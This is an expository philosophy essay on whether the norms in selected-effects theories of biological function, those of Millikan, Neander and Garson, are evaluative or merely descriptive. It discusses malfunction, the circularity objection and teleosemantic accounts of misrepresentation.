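# Are the norms in selected-effects functions evaluative or merely descriptive?

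## Functions, malfunctions and the meanings of "normative"

In biology and medicine, the function of a part of a living thing is what that part is for. Hearts are for pumping blood, and stomachs are for digesting food. Doctors and biologists say that a heart in cardiac arrest is still for pumping, and that something has gone wrong with it because it has stopped doing what it is "supposed to" do. Philosophers therefore call functions "normative". The word suggests values and obligations, but philosophers disagree about how far functions involve either. Some think that a working heart really is good in some respect, or that there is a genuine "ought" which a stopped heart fails to satisfy. Others think that "supposed to" conveys only a fact about what earlier hearts did that helped to keep hearts in existence.

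The dispute centres on the selected-effects theory, which Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others developed from the 1980s onwards. Such theories dominate discussion of normative functions in the philosophy of biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). They also support teleosemantics, a large project in the philosophy of mind that uses functions to explain what mental states represent and how they can be mistaken. On this approach, a false belief goes wrong in something like the way a stopped heart does. If the sense in which a heart is "supposed to" pump blood turned out to involve an obligation, teleosemantics would have explained one puzzling kind of norm in terms of another.

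### Function, accident and malfunction

When asked what a function is, biologists often say that a trait's function is what it does. In *The Strangeness of Functions*, the philosopher Justin Garson (2019) gives two reasons why this cannot be right.

Traits do many things that are not their functions. Noses draw in air and hold up glasses, but nobody thinks that noses are for holding up glasses. Zebra stripes probably serve to deter biting flies, and they also entertain tourists. The heart makes a beating sound, which a doctor may find very useful. Philosophers call such side effects accidents, even when they are welcome. A theory of function has to distinguish functions from accidents, and it can't do so by usefulness alone, because holding up glasses is useful too.

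The short answer also fails for parts that have stopped working. If a drug overdose shuts down someone's stomach, the stomach digests nothing, but it is still a stomach and digesting is still its function. It malfunctions because it has a function it cannot perform. Most physical things cannot malfunction. As Barandiaran remarks in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, a planet does nothing wrong when its orbit becomes unstable, and neither does a snow crystal when it melts.

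Failing to perform a function is also different from having no function. Burelli (2019), in *Norms from Nature*, illustrates the difference with eyes. A species that has lived in a dark cave for many generations may keep residual eyes that are no longer for seeing, so their failure to see is not a malfunction. If an animal outside the cave loses its sight in an accident, its eyes malfunction because they are still for seeing.

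The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists both distinctions, function from accident and function from malfunction, among the usual demands on a naturalistic theory of function, though it notes that not everyone accepts them.

The selected-effects theory meets both demands by looking to the past. A trait's function is the effect for which natural selection, or some similar process, favoured traits of its kind. Ancestral hearts helped animals leave more offspring by pumping blood, not by making a beating sound. A heart in cardiac arrest has the same ancestry as any other heart, and therefore the same function. Garson writes in a later article that a trait's history determines whether it has a function, while its present condition determines whether it can perform that function. He compares having a function to being a sibling, which a person remains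 even when ill.

Robert Cummins's rival account of systemic functions identifies a part's function with its present contribution to some capacity of a larger system. On this account, if a heart with a hole in its septum cannot circulate enough blood, it lacks the function of doing so. Cummins accepts this result and rejects the demand for an account of malfunction.

Some of the disagreement may come from the word "function" itself. Garson follows Neander in thinking that life scientists use it in at least two ways. In a minimal sense, a structure's functions are the activities it makes possible, as the kneecap makes it possible to straighten the leg. If an accident crushes the kneecap, nothing has malfunctioned in this minimal sense, because the structure has changed and now permits different activities. "Supposed to" applies only to the richer sense of function, which allows for accidents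 and malfunctions.

### Four uses of "normative"

"Normativity" is a recent label for a field of philosophy. Finlay (2010), in *Recent Work on Normativity*, searched the Philosopher's Index, a bibliographic database, for titles containing the word. He found none before 1980, three from the 1980s, 76 from the 1990s and 218 from the 2000s up to the time of his search. He also warns that such a convenient label may lump together things that philosophers should keep separate.

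A knee that bends less far than most people's, or further, departs from a norm in the sense of a statistical average, but pointing this out does not criticise the knee. The average is a descriptive norm, meaning a standard that things can depart from, stated without implying that departing is bad or that anyone ought to avoid it. Descriptive norms need not be averages. Finlay counts as a norm any criterion that a thing can match or fail to match, so even a shopping list qualifies, because a shopper can compare the contents of a trolley with it.

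"This is a bad knee" goes further. It is an evaluative claim, a claim that something is good or bad in some respect. "You should rest it" is a prescriptive claim, a claim about what someone ought to do or what ought to be the case. The prescriptive claim doesn't follow from the evaluative one, though people easily move from one to the other because people with bad knees usually should rest them. Someone with a bad knee should run on it if the building is on fire, and a runner with two perfect knees should perhaps rest them the day before a race.

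Tappolet, in *The normativity of evaluative concepts*, gives a more general reason for distinguishing evaluation from prescription. Good, bad and indifferent form one family of closely linked concepts, and anyone who understands them knows that what is good is not bad. Obligatory, permissible and forbidden form another, and any two of them can be defined in terms of the third. The links between the two families are looser. Some philosophers analyse the good as whatever it is fitting to approve of, and G. E. Moore held that one must do an action if and only if it has the best consequences. These proposals may be true, but someone could fully understand them and still doubt them. Rudolf Carnap, however, thought that "killing is bad" was a command in a misleading grammatical form, and so differed from "do not kill" only in wording.

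Finally, some rules apply to people without giving them any reason to comply. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, imagine a boy, Jacob, who writes rules for everyone who enters his treehouse, including a rule to speak in rhyme. A visitor who doesn't rhyme "ought" to have done so, relative to Jacob's rules, but has done nothing that anyone needs to worry about. Finlay borrows a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson in which a chess player learns that hundreds of people will die unless she moves her bishop horizontally. The rules of chess forbid the move, but Thomson thinks it silly to suppose that the player has any obligation to obey them.

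An authoritative norm, unlike the rules of a treehouse, by itself gives someone a reason to comply. An everyday example, mentioned in Laitinen's *Varieties of Normativity*, is the law about which side of the road to drive on. It applies to drivers whether or not they feel like taking part. Because the law requires it, they have good reason to keep to that side, and ought to. We use words like "ought" and "should" for both kinds of norm, so grammar does not mark the difference. "You should rest your knee" might report what a training plan prescribes, or it might be meant as a conclusion about what you really should do. Philosophers dispute whether any norms are authoritative in this strong sense. McPherson and Plunkett cite some who deny that there are any, and others, including Philippa Foot, who have doubted that the idea makes sense.

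Philosophers use "normative" in all these cases. Eklund's *Normative Concepts* applies it to both evaluative and prescriptive concepts, and to the rules of chess and etiquette as well as morality, but notes that others reserve it for "ought" and its relatives, or for authoritative norms only. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* describes a broad sense that includes a heart or a man-made blood pump doing its job better or worse, and a narrower sense that involves shared and enforceable standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on mental content points out that people also readily speak of purely descriptive norms, as in statistics. It reports that defenders of teleosemantics classify functional norms as descriptive, and suggests that they may all agree that no "ought" follows from a statement of function without a further premise.

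Two people can agree on every biological fact about a stopped heart and still describe it in ways that sound opposed. When Garson calls functions normative in *The Strangeness of Functions*, he means only that traits can malfunction, and he expressly sets aside values, goals and oughts. He reports that people sometimes hear his full explanation of how malfunction is possible and then ask how he explains the normativity of functions. In his usage, the explanation has already answered that question, though he does not insist that everyone else adopt this usage. Burelli also starts from the possibility of malfunction, but he concludes that functions supply natural standards of good and bad performance, and he quotes Neander calling a function an "evaluative standard". This difference may be partly verbal, but it is not wholly verbal if "good performance" means more than "performance of the kind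 for which selection favoured the trait".

### Standards, goodness and benefit

The question of whether functional norms are evaluative can therefore mean three things. The first is whether past selection sets a standard that a heart can meet or fail to meet. The second is whether, given such a standard, it is good in any respect when a heart meets it. The third is whether meeting the standard is good for the thing that meets it.

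The parasite that causes African sleeping sickness has a protein coat whose function, as Garson describes it, is to help the parasite escape its host's immune system. The coat changes about once a week, so by the time the immune system can recognise one version, the parasite has another. If selection sets standards, the coat meets its standard when it keeps escaping detection and fails when the immune system quickly recognises it. But nobody would infer from the coat's success that something good has happened to the world.

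An obvious reply is that the coat is at least a good coat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) distinguishes "that is a good knife", where "good" applies to a kind of thing, from "it is good that you came", where it applies to a state of affairs. Jack can be a good thief although it is not good that he steals. The coat may likewise be good of its kind, meaning good by the standard for such coats. That leaves open whether calling it good of its kind evaluates the coat or merely repeats that it does what selection favoured.

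The same entry has a third construction, "it is good for him to talk to her", which usually concerns a person's welfare. Being good of a kind does not guarantee this either. Sharpness makes a knife a good knife, but it benefits the cook. The phrase "good for" is also an unreliable sign that something has a welfare. People say that a day in the sun in the wrong outfit will not be good for a tan line, but a tan line has no interests that anyone would weigh against a person's. To say that a thing has a good of its own is to say that the thing itself can be better or worse off.

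A trait's function can differ from its benefit even in living things, though they seem better candidates than knives for a link between the two. Burelli's example is a polar bear at the equator, whose fur performs its function of retaining heat very well while the bear dies of heat stroke. He also imagines a bear born with a mutation that gives it many extra sweat glands, which would kill it in the Arctic. Someone takes it to the equator, where the glands keep it alive. The glands are plainly good for the bear, but on a historical theory cooling is not their function, because selection has not yet favoured them for it.

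The bear example also shows that "the thing that meets the standard" is ambiguous. The fur retains heat and the heart pumps, but when people ask who benefits, they usually mean the whole animal. The claim that pumping is good for the animal is more familiar than the claim that it is good for the heart, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Even if something benefits the animal, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to promote it. A doctor can accept that the sleeping-sickness parasite benefits from its changing coat without seeing that as a reason to protect the coat.

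Answering "no" doesn't settle the matter any more than answering "yes" does. Someone who follows Cummins will deny that a heart with a hole in its septum falls short of any standard that comes with being a heart, but can still think the hole is very bad for the patient.

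## How past selection sets a standard that a thing can fail

When biologists say that zebra stripes are for deterring biting flies, they are often trying to explain why zebras have stripes. Garson points out that this is puzzling, because stripes can deter flies only once they exist, so it is unclear how deterring flies could explain their existence. The selected-effects theory grew out of attempts to solve this puzzle, and its account of malfunction comes from the same solution.

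### Three definitions

In 1973, Larry Wright published the analysis on which most later versions are based. For Wright, "the function of X is Z" means that X is there because it does Z, and that Z is a consequence of X's being there. Zebras have stripes because stripes deter flies, and the stripes result in flies being deterred. The "because" condition separates functions from accidents, since people don't have noses because noses hold up glasses. Neither condition refers to anything good, though Wright later amended the analysis to include the notion of a virtue.

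A stopped heart is a problem for Wright's analysis. It doesn't pump, so it can hardly be there because it pumps. Wright denied that his "because" reduces to a claim about the past, so he can't give the obvious answer that the heart is there because earlier hearts pumped. Millikan (1989, *In Defense of Proper Functions*) complains that he never explains how a truth about what hearts do now could cause a heart to exist now.

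Millikan also objects to how Wright handles failure when he discusses purposeful behaviour. He starts with behaviour that reaches its goal, then loosens the description to include behaviour that merely "tends to" reach it. Millikan asks how strong the tendency has to be, and thinks any answer would be arbitrary. The looser description would also make failed attempts borderline cases of purpose, which she thinks is plainly wrong. A cat that misses the mouse was still hunting. Being a borderline case also differs from being defective, since a monograph may be a borderline case of a book without being a defective one.

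Millikan's definition replaces Wright's "because" with a history of copying. Roughly, a thing has the proper function of doing F if it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier things that did F, and if it exists partly because they did. The copied features must have helped the earlier things to do F. Unlike Wright's formula, this definition lets a stopped heart keep its function, because it includes no condition about what the heart does now. It also excludes some things to which Wright's formula seems to give functions. On a beach where the softer rocks have worn away, the remaining rocks are there because they are hard enough to withstand erosion, but nobody thinks that withstanding erosion is what their hardness is for. Rocks are not copies of earlier rocks, so they have no functions on Millikan's definition, although Garson has since extended the theory to some things that persist without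 copying.

The full version, in Millikan's 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, has three conditions. Some of the thing's ancestors must have done F. They must have done it partly because of some feature, so that having the feature correlated with doing F in a group where some things lacked it. And this correlation must help to explain why the thing exists, for instance because it led to more copying. Some things in the group must lack the feature because selection needs alternatives. If every zebra had always had stripes, striped coats could not have replaced any other kind.

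Hearts raise a further difficulty because they don't copy themselves. Parents pass on copies of genes, and the genes build new hearts. Millikan therefore allows things to form a family if they all come from producers whose function is to make things of that sort. A malformed heart can belong to such a family if it resembles normal members in some respects and came about in roughly the normal way. She accepts that "roughly" leaves some cases open, so there may be no fact about whether a growth on an animal's forehead is a malformed eye or only a misplaced lump of tissue.

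She also recognises derived functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. A caddis fly larva builds a case out of small stones. Selection never favoured those stones, but the case gets a function from the function of the mechanism that builds it.

Millikan defined function in general terms, as a matter of past performances that led to more copying, and meant her definition to cover words, customs and screwdrivers as well as kidneys. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, gave a more specific definition for the parts of organisms only. On her account, the function of a part is to do whatever parts of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their own reproduction plus the help they gave relatives to reproduce) and caused natural selection to favour the genes that produce the part.

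Millikan and Neander also disagree about what kind of definition they are giving. Critics had objected that William Harvey discovered the function of the heart in the seventeenth century without knowing anything about natural selection, so natural selection can't be part of what "function" means. Millikan replies that she isn't analysing what anyone means. Her definition is like the chemist's definition of water as H2O, which people didn't need to know to talk about water. Neander thinks it is a mistake to defend the theory by giving up on conceptual analysis, and she defends her version as an analysis of the concept biologists use.

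### An invented herd

An invented example shows how these definitions produce a standard. Suppose 10% of the zebras in a large population have stripes and the rest are plain, and every foal has the same coat as its mother. Flies land less often on striped zebras and so bite them less. For that reason alone, striped zebras leave 1.05 offspring for every 1.00 left by plain zebras.

If p is the striped share in one generation, the share in the next is 1.05p / (1.05p + 1 − p). Starting from 10%, that gives 0.105 / 1.005, or about 10.4%. The ratio of striped to plain zebras starts at one to nine and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. After about 45 generations the two kinds are equally common. Striped zebras make up 90% of the population when the ratio reaches nine to one, which is 81 times its starting value. This takes about 90 generations, since 1.05^90 is about 81.

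Suppose also that the gene for stripes makes the hooves slightly darker, and that dark hooves have no effect on anything. Dark hooves also spread from 10% to 90% along with the stripes, but they have no function because they did nothing to cause that spread.

A fault in skin development leaves one foal in the ninetieth generation with stripes so blurred that flies land on her as readily as on a zebra without stripes. Her stripes still have the function of deterring flies.

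1. Her stripes come from a gene that she inherited from a long line of striped ancestors.
2. The stripes of those ancestors deterred flies.
3. Because they did, striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones, and this is part of the explanation of why the gene is now common and why this foal has it.
4. So deterring flies is the function of her stripes.
5. Her stripes cannot deter flies, so they malfunction.

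The blurring comes in only at the last step, because the earlier ones concern her ancestors and what she inherited from them.

If a zebra foal with sharp stripes grows up in a zoo without flies, her stripes deter nothing, but there is nothing wrong with them. Millikan explains how they differ from blurred stripes by appealing to what she calls Normal conditions, the conditions in which a thing's ancestors succeeded in performing its function. The foal's stripes would deter flies in conditions like those, but blurred stripes would not.

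Normal conditions need not be common. Most sperm never meet an egg, and Millikan thinks it quite possible that the typical mating display fails to attract a mate. The standard is not an average either. *Selection is Inescapable*, a post on the Brains blog, discusses the problem of pandemic dysfunctions, which goes back to Neander. If a disease blinded nearly every member of a species, blindness would be typical, but their eyes would still be malfunctioning. A standard based on what most eyes now do would give the wrong result. The disease would not immediately change a standard based on what ancestral eyes did, so the blind eyes would still fail it.

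No premise in the argument about the foal contains a value term or assumes that avoiding bites is good or that zebras ought to survive. "Advantage" and "success" may sound like praise, but here they refer only to numbers of offspring, and the argument would work equally well for a parasite that left 1.05 offspring for every 1.00 left by its rivals. "Malfunction" doesn't introduce a value either, if it means only an inability to perform a function. So a standard that things can fail to meet can be derived without evaluative premises. Someone may still hold that the conclusion is evaluative, but they would have to show what makes it so.

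Millikan accepts that making functions depend on history has counterintuitive results. She asks readers to imagine that molecules come together by chance and form an exact double of the reader. The double's heart pumps blood as well as anyone's, but it has no ancestors and isn't a copy of anything, so on her definition it has no function and would not be malfunctioning if it stopped. She writes that the double "falls under no norms". Many people would say that such a heart is obviously for pumping, and she compares them to people who mistake fool's gold for gold. The comparison is fair if functions do depend on history, but that is the point in dispute, so the example will not persuade anyone who doubts it.

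### Can a thing that cannot perform belong to the type?

Neander's definition refers to what parts of the same type did in the past. The argument about the foal therefore depends on counting her blurred stripes as the same type of thing as her ancestors' sharp ones. Paul Sheldon Davies argued in his book *Norms of Nature* (2001) that selected-effects theorists are not entitled to do this. Davies defends systemic functions and thinks that biology should do without malfunctions altogether. His argument, as Glenn Parsons, in a review of *Norms of Nature*, reconstructs it, goes roughly like this:

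1. A thing can malfunction only if it has a function.
2. On the selected-effects theory, a thing has a function only if it belongs to a type that selection favoured for doing something.
3. The property that selection favoured is what defines the type. For hearts, that property is pumping blood.
4. So a thing without the property does not belong to the type.
5. So a heart that can't pump does not have the function of pumping, and cannot malfunction.

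Ed Brandon, in a 2001 review of *Norms of Nature*, explains why Davies thinks that selection defines types so narrowly. Selection requires a general type with variation in it, and favours one variety over another. In the invented herd, the general type is the zebra coat, and the varieties are coats that deter flies and coats that don't. If the function of deterring flies belongs to the general type, plain coats have it too, so every plain zebra in the original population had a malfunctioning coat, which is absurd. But if the function belongs only to coats that deter flies, the foal's coat doesn't have it.

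Davies argues that people still believe in malfunctions because of what they have come to expect. We have examined many hearts and found that they pump, so we expect the next one to pump, and when it doesn't, we say that something has gone wrong. In his view, nothing in the heart's history corresponds to this expectation. Parsons finds this too sketchy to be convincing. His explanation also has trouble with the mating displays, since an observer who had watched hundreds of them fail would expect the next one to fail and could still think it was for attracting a mate.

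Parsons's main reply is that the fourth step does not follow from the third. A property can define a type without every member of the type having it. An army might identify a regiment as the one whose soldiers held a certain bridge two hundred years ago. A recruit who joined last week belongs to that regiment, although he has never seen the bridge and would not defend it. Similarly, hearts may be the type whose earlier members helped their owners to survive by pumping. This requires that many hearts pumped, but as Parsons says, it hardly seems necessary that all of them did or could.

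The objection also proves less than Davies supposes. Most hearts that stop have worked for decades. Even if a heart had to be able to pump to join the type, Davies would need a separate argument to show that it leaves the type when it loses that ability. The difficult cases are parts that never worked properly, such as the foal's stripes. In Holt-Oram syndrome, a rare inherited condition, a mutation in a single gene can leave a baby with a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart.

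For these cases, the usual reply is that membership depends on descent. The baby's heart is a heart because it developed by nearly the same process that made its parents' hearts, with one gene altered. The foal's stripes come from the same gene as her ancestors' stripes. This makes the type broad enough to include blurred stripes but narrow enough to exclude the plain coats of the original population, which descend from other plain coats. Descent has to run through the process that makes the particular part. Otherwise, a person's lungs would count as malfunctioning hearts, because they too come from ancestors with hearts.

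Some cases remain unclear. If a mutation gave a foal of striped parents a completely plain coat, one could say that her stripes had malfunctioned so badly that none appeared, or that she had no stripes and so nothing to malfunction. Millikan's lump of tissue on the forehead is a similar case. But these unclear cases don't make the clear ones doubtful, and Davies's argument works only if no trait can ever fail to perform its historical function because of a defect.

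Neander and Alex Rosenberg developed the appeal to descent further in *Solving the Circularity Problem for Functions* (2012). *Function Attributions Depend on the Explanatory Context* (Nanay 2012) summarises their proposal. Individual parts form lineages, so one person's heart is in a lineage with her mother's heart and her daughter's. Biologists can divide a lineage into segments according to what selection was favouring at the time. All the parts in a segment where selection favoured doing F belong to the same type and have the function of doing F. A part's place in the lineage does not depend on whether it can do F. On this account, the residual eyes of cave animals don't malfunction, because they fall in a late segment, in which selection no longer favoured seeing.

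Davies raises a more general doubt by asking what in a history of selection could produce a norm. Parsons thinks the question makes no sense if having a function just is having a certain history, because the history then doesn't have to produce anything further. This seems right as a defence of the standard in the zebra example, since that standard is just what ancestral stripes did that led them to spread. Brandon is more sympathetic to Davies. He thinks that if selected-effects theorists want "supposed to" to mean more than that, they need to explain what more it means.

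### The charge of circularity

Neander and Rosenberg were replying to Bence Nanay, who had argued in 2010 that the selected-effects theory is circular. Capraru (2018), in *Note on the individuation of biological traits*, explains the circle using one particular heart: it has the function of pumping blood because it is a heart and selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, but it is a heart rather than a liver because it has the function of pumping blood.

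Lineages are supposed to break the circle. If the organ has its function because it comes from a lineage that selection favoured for pumping, we can explain its function without calling it a heart. Nanay answers that the circle comes back as soon as we try to say what belongs to the lineage. To put my heart in a lineage with an organ in my mother's body, I have to pick out the right organ, and I do that by recognising it as a heart.

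Some of Neander and Rosenberg's own earlier work seems to help him. Biologists call parts of different animals homologous when they come from the same part in a common ancestor. Rosenberg and Neander (2009), in *Are Homologies (Selected Effect or Causal Role) Function Free?*, argued that very many judgements of homology depend on first deciding what the parts are for. The tiny bones of the mammalian ear, for instance, are homologous to bones in reptile jaws and to the gill arches of jawless fish. Neander had argued that ear bones are a type of their own partly because they serve hearing. If biologists can't trace descent without knowing functions, they can't use descent to explain functions.

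Capraru's solution is to trace the lineage one generation at a time. If my kidney is in the same lineage as my father's, and his is in the same lineage as his mother's, then mine is in the same lineage as hers. A chain of such steps can reach back ten million years without anyone having to compare the kidneys at its two ends. Each step requires only that a child's organ grew by means of genes and other developmental machinery inherited from the parent, which biologists can describe in physical and chemical terms. Over millions of years evolution may replace all the genes involved, so that only a shared function seems to connect the early organs with the late ones, but it doesn't replace them all between a parent and a child.

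This appears to answer the charge. A child's organ and the matching organ in the mother belong to one lineage because of how the child's organ developed, and it would have developed that way even if nobody had ever thought about what hearts do. Nanay is right that people usually find the matching organ by looking for the heart, but that concerns only how they find it. However, Capraru's chain explains only why a malformed heart is a heart. He agrees that explaining why it is malfunctioning still requires mentioning selection.

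Nanay defines the function of a part without appealing to history, by what that very part would do if things were slightly different. Roughly, pumping is a heart's function if, among the situations where it pumps, pumping helps its owner survive and reproduce in those most like the actual one. A stopped heart can meet that condition, so the definition allows for malfunction without mentioning ancestors or types. But on his view, which situations count as similar enough depends on what the investigator is trying to explain. If a part changes through mutation, one investigator may hold its surroundings fixed and another may hold the part fixed and vary the surroundings, and they can correctly assign it different functions. What the part is supposed to do would then vary with the inquiry, whereas on the selected-effects theory past selection determines it.

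### Do selected effects explain traits?

Wright's puzzle was about explanation, and selected-effects theorists have long claimed that selected-effect functions are special because they explain why traits exist. In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, Christie, Brusse and colleagues argue that in many ordinary cases of evolution these functions do not explain why traits exist. Paul Griffiths, who co-wrote the paper, had published his own selected-effects definition in 1993.

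Christie and colleagues begin with zebras like the invented herd above, and agree that the function explains the stripes in that case. But that example assumes that the flies never change. Suppose instead that flies evolve quickly and specialise in whatever coat is most common. Stripes now reduce bites only while they are rare. In terms of the earlier numbers, striped zebras might leave 1.05 offspring for every 1.00 when they make up 10% of the population, exactly 1.00 when they make up half, and fewer than 1.00 beyond that. Their share would climb towards 50% and stay there. If the flies' preferences lagged behind the zebras' coats, it could instead rise and fall without end, and Christie and colleagues point out that stripes would then increase bites roughly half the time. Under the definitions, the function of stripes is still to deter flies. But how common the stripes are is explained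 by their rarity and the flies' response to it, which the statement of function leaves out.

Their real case is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Some of these birds have red heads and high testosterone, and drive black-headed birds away from nesting holes. But red-headed birds also fight each other, and the more of them there are, the more time they spend fighting instead of caring for their young. In the wild there are about three black-headed birds for every red-headed one, and at that ratio the two kinds do equally well. On the selected-effects theory, the function of the red-headed birds' hormones is to win nesting holes. That function does not explain why a quarter of the birds have them, or why the two kinds coexist.

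A defender can reply that a function has to explain only why some birds have the trait at all. Garson holds this view about traits in general. He says that past selection is only part of the explanation of a trait, and that it explains why the trait's frequency is above zero. Among ruffs, a kind of wading bird, about 1% of males look like females, and Garson thinks that their unusual features have functions even though selection keeps them rare. Christie and colleagues answer that even this modest claim is hard to defend for the finches. According to the biologists' models, a population of only red-headed birds would collapse, so one cannot explain why any red-headed birds exist without mentioning the black-headed ones.

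Changing environments cause a similar problem. Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely, and that one kind of plant leaves 1 descendant in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, while a more cautious kind leaves 0.71 in both. The first kind has the higher average, 0.75, but reproduction multiplies from year to year. After one good year and one bad year, the first kind has 0.5 descendants for each original plant, and the cautious kind has about 0.504. Over many years, the cautious kind comes to outnumber the first. Explaining this requires considering the good and bad years together. Millikan's Normal conditions include only the occasions on which a trait succeeded, so an explanation limited to them leaves out half of the years.

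Christie and colleagues add that signals and communication are among the traits least likely to fit the simple picture. An alarm call is useless unless other animals respond to it, and responding is useless unless the calls are reliable, so the value of each depends on how common the other is. Teleosemantics, which Millikan and Neander developed, relies on the functions of these traits. The exceptions Christie and colleagues mention are cases of one-sided exploitation, such as an orchid that attracts male wasps by imitating a female, and these are poor models for communication in general.

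They see two ways to defend the theory, and a problem with each. Its defenders could claim only that a function has some bearing on why a trait exists. But defenders of rival theories could then claim the same, since whatever helps to keep an organism alive has some bearing on why its parts are there. Even the sound of the heartbeat might qualify, because doctors with stethoscopes have used it to save many lives. Or defenders could restrict the theory to traits that evolved in the simple way, but then it could no longer do much of what philosophers wanted it to do.

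The damage to the idea of malfunction is smaller. If a red-headed finch's hormones fail to rise, they cannot do what its ancestors' hormones did to spread the trait, even if that effect only partly explains how common red-headed finches are. So selection can still set a standard in that case. But if a few black-headed birds invaded a population of red-headed ones, the red-headed birds might do worse than their rivals until the population reached its final balance. Christie and colleagues conclude that the red-headed birds' aggressiveness would then have no selected-effect function, although it evolved by natural selection.

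Christie and colleagues reserve the term "Proper function" for functions that provide an objective criterion for whether a trait is intact or broken, and argue that selected effects qualify only if they explain traits in a way that no rival kind of function does. If they don't, a stopped heart still fails to do what ancestral hearts did, but biologists can also judge it by other standards, such as what would keep this patient alive. Selected-effects theorists would then need another reason to say that the ancestral effect is what the heart is really supposed to produce.

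## What Millikan and Neander claim for functional norms

Millikan and Neander don't need a phrase as strong as "really supposed to." Both have denied in print that natural selection puts values or obligations into nature, though it is easy to read them that way because they call functions normative and write about what hearts are supposed to do.

### "Proper", "normative" and "supposed to"

In *Biofunctions*, Millikan explains that she coined the term "proper function" and took "proper" from the Latin *proprius*, "one's own", so a thing's proper function is the function that belongs to it. She did not intend the word to prescribe or evaluate anything, though she admits that it leans towards evaluation in the everyday phrase "functioning properly".

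Millikan calls proper functions normative, but by a norm she means any measure from which things can actually depart. Even a regularity is a norm in this sense. Someone who looks at the western sky and says that it ought to be sunny tomorrow isn't demanding anything of the weather. Millikan treats "supposed to" in the same way. In her 1984 book, she defines it in naturalistic terms and lists it in a glossary of technical terms.

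These definitions settle what Millikan means, but not whether anything that fits them must involve something good.

Neander made a similar disclaimer on behalf of teleosemantics as a whole. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories of mental content, she wrote that the norms of functions and of mental content both fall on the "is" side of any divide between "is" and "ought". Peter Schulte's 2022 revision of the entry, which carries both their names, makes the point in nearly the same words. The divide goes back to David Hume, who warned against deriving "ought" from "is". If functional norms were prescriptive, explaining them by facts about selection would seem to ignore his warning. Both versions add that it is unclear whether such norms are "genuinely" normative, because it is unclear what genuine normativity requires.

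Millikan and Neander may differ over whether biological purposes are literal. In the earlier version, Neander suggests that Millikan's talk of "biological purpose" is probably a metaphor. Millikan seems to take it more literally, since she allows that proper functions may turn out to be what purposes really are. But even a literal purpose need not be a good one, as the changing coat of the sleeping-sickness parasite shows.

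Neander's book *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) uses "normative" in the same thin sense. Mendelovici and Bourget report in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* that she calls functions normative because they permit malfunction. She prefers the selected-effects theory of functions but leaves open other ways of understanding them. Martinez, in a review of the book, describes its view of the normativity of meaning just as modestly: some representations count as correct and others as incorrect because of what they mean.

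The phrase "evaluative standard", which Burelli quotes from Neander, fits awkwardly with all this. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also says that we "evaluate" beliefs as true or false and motor instructions as correctly or incorrectly executed. Evaluating something in that sense only means checking it against a standard. If Neander meant "evaluative" in that sense, she did not contradict herself.

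Garson uses "normative" to mean only that traits can malfunction, a use he describes as "fairly deflationary". He thinks that even this limited normativity is indispensable, because much of biomedicine consists of documenting how parts of the body fail, and would make little sense if they could not. He also insists that functions do not depend on what anyone values. In his view, whether ADHD is a dysfunction or just a different way for a mind to work depends on how it evolved, not on what a society finds convenient.

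### Why teleosemantics needs a standard

Millikan wanted to explain purposes and representations, not norms in general. She describes false representation as one form of unfulfilled purpose.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what goes wrong without a standard. Suppose a mental state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. Then a small fox causes Joan to enter the state cats usually cause. Most people would say Joan has mistaken a fox for a cat. But on this crude theory, her state can't represent cats, because something else has now caused it. At best it represents "a cat or a small fox", in which case Joan is right. Anything that looks like a mistake changes what the state represents, so it is no longer a mistake.

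Functions offer a solution. If past selection or learning determined what Joan's state is supposed to correspond to, today's fox can't change that, so the state still represents cats and is false.

Garson points out that teleosemantics would be circular if it explained representation by functions and then explained functions by mental states, such as people's goals and interests. That gives its defenders a special reason to keep values out of their account of functions.

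But the threat of circularity arises only for values that depend on someone's attitudes. Garson himself finds it strange that philosophers use "naturalism" to exclude values as well as supernatural beings. This use seems to assume that any values must be subjective, which neo-Aristotelians deny. If pumping blood were good for an animal regardless of what anyone thought, a theory could define functions partly by that good without presupposing minds. The threat therefore doesn't show that functional norms are value-free.

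### The toad and the cardboard worm

Suppose an experimenter pulls a thin strip of dark cardboard past a hungry toad, and the toad snaps at it. The toad seems to have made a mistake, and teleosemantics should be able to explain what the mistake consists in.

Egan (2022), in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, summarises the neuroscience that Neander relies on. Toads turn towards things that look like worms, meaning things of constant width that move in the direction of their length. Three kinds of cells carry signals about moving things from the eye to the brain, but none of them responds in a pattern that matches the toad's behaviour, so the brain has to process their signals further. The optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that contains maps of the visual field, has cells called T5-2 cells. When these fire, the toad turns towards the corresponding place.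 If anything in the toad represents its prey, the firing of these cells is the best candidate.

On Millikan's theory, what the firing represents depends mainly on the mechanism that uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reasoning for frogs, which catch insects in much the same way, and it carries over to toads:

1. The toad's prey-catching mechanism exists today because it fed the toad's ancestors.
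2. It fed them, in the usual way, on occasions when the cells fired and there was food in the corresponding place.
3. So the firing is supposed to coincide with food in that place, and this is what it represents.
4. There is only cardboard there now.
5. So the firing is false.

The first, second and fourth steps are claims about what happened or what is there. The third adds a theory of representation, but no claim that feeding toads is good or that anyone ought to help them find worms.

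Like the sharp-striped zebra in the zoo, this toad has nothing wrong with it. Its eyes, brain and tongue are doing what its ancestors' did, and only the food is missing. So a representation can be false even though every part of the animal is working. It can also be true when something has gone wrong. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, report Millikan's example of someone who infers from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, when by chance he is. The belief is true, and it will guide the person's behaviour just as well as if the evidence had been good. Truth and falsity therefore need a standard other than being in working order, though on Millikan's account that standard still comes from functions.

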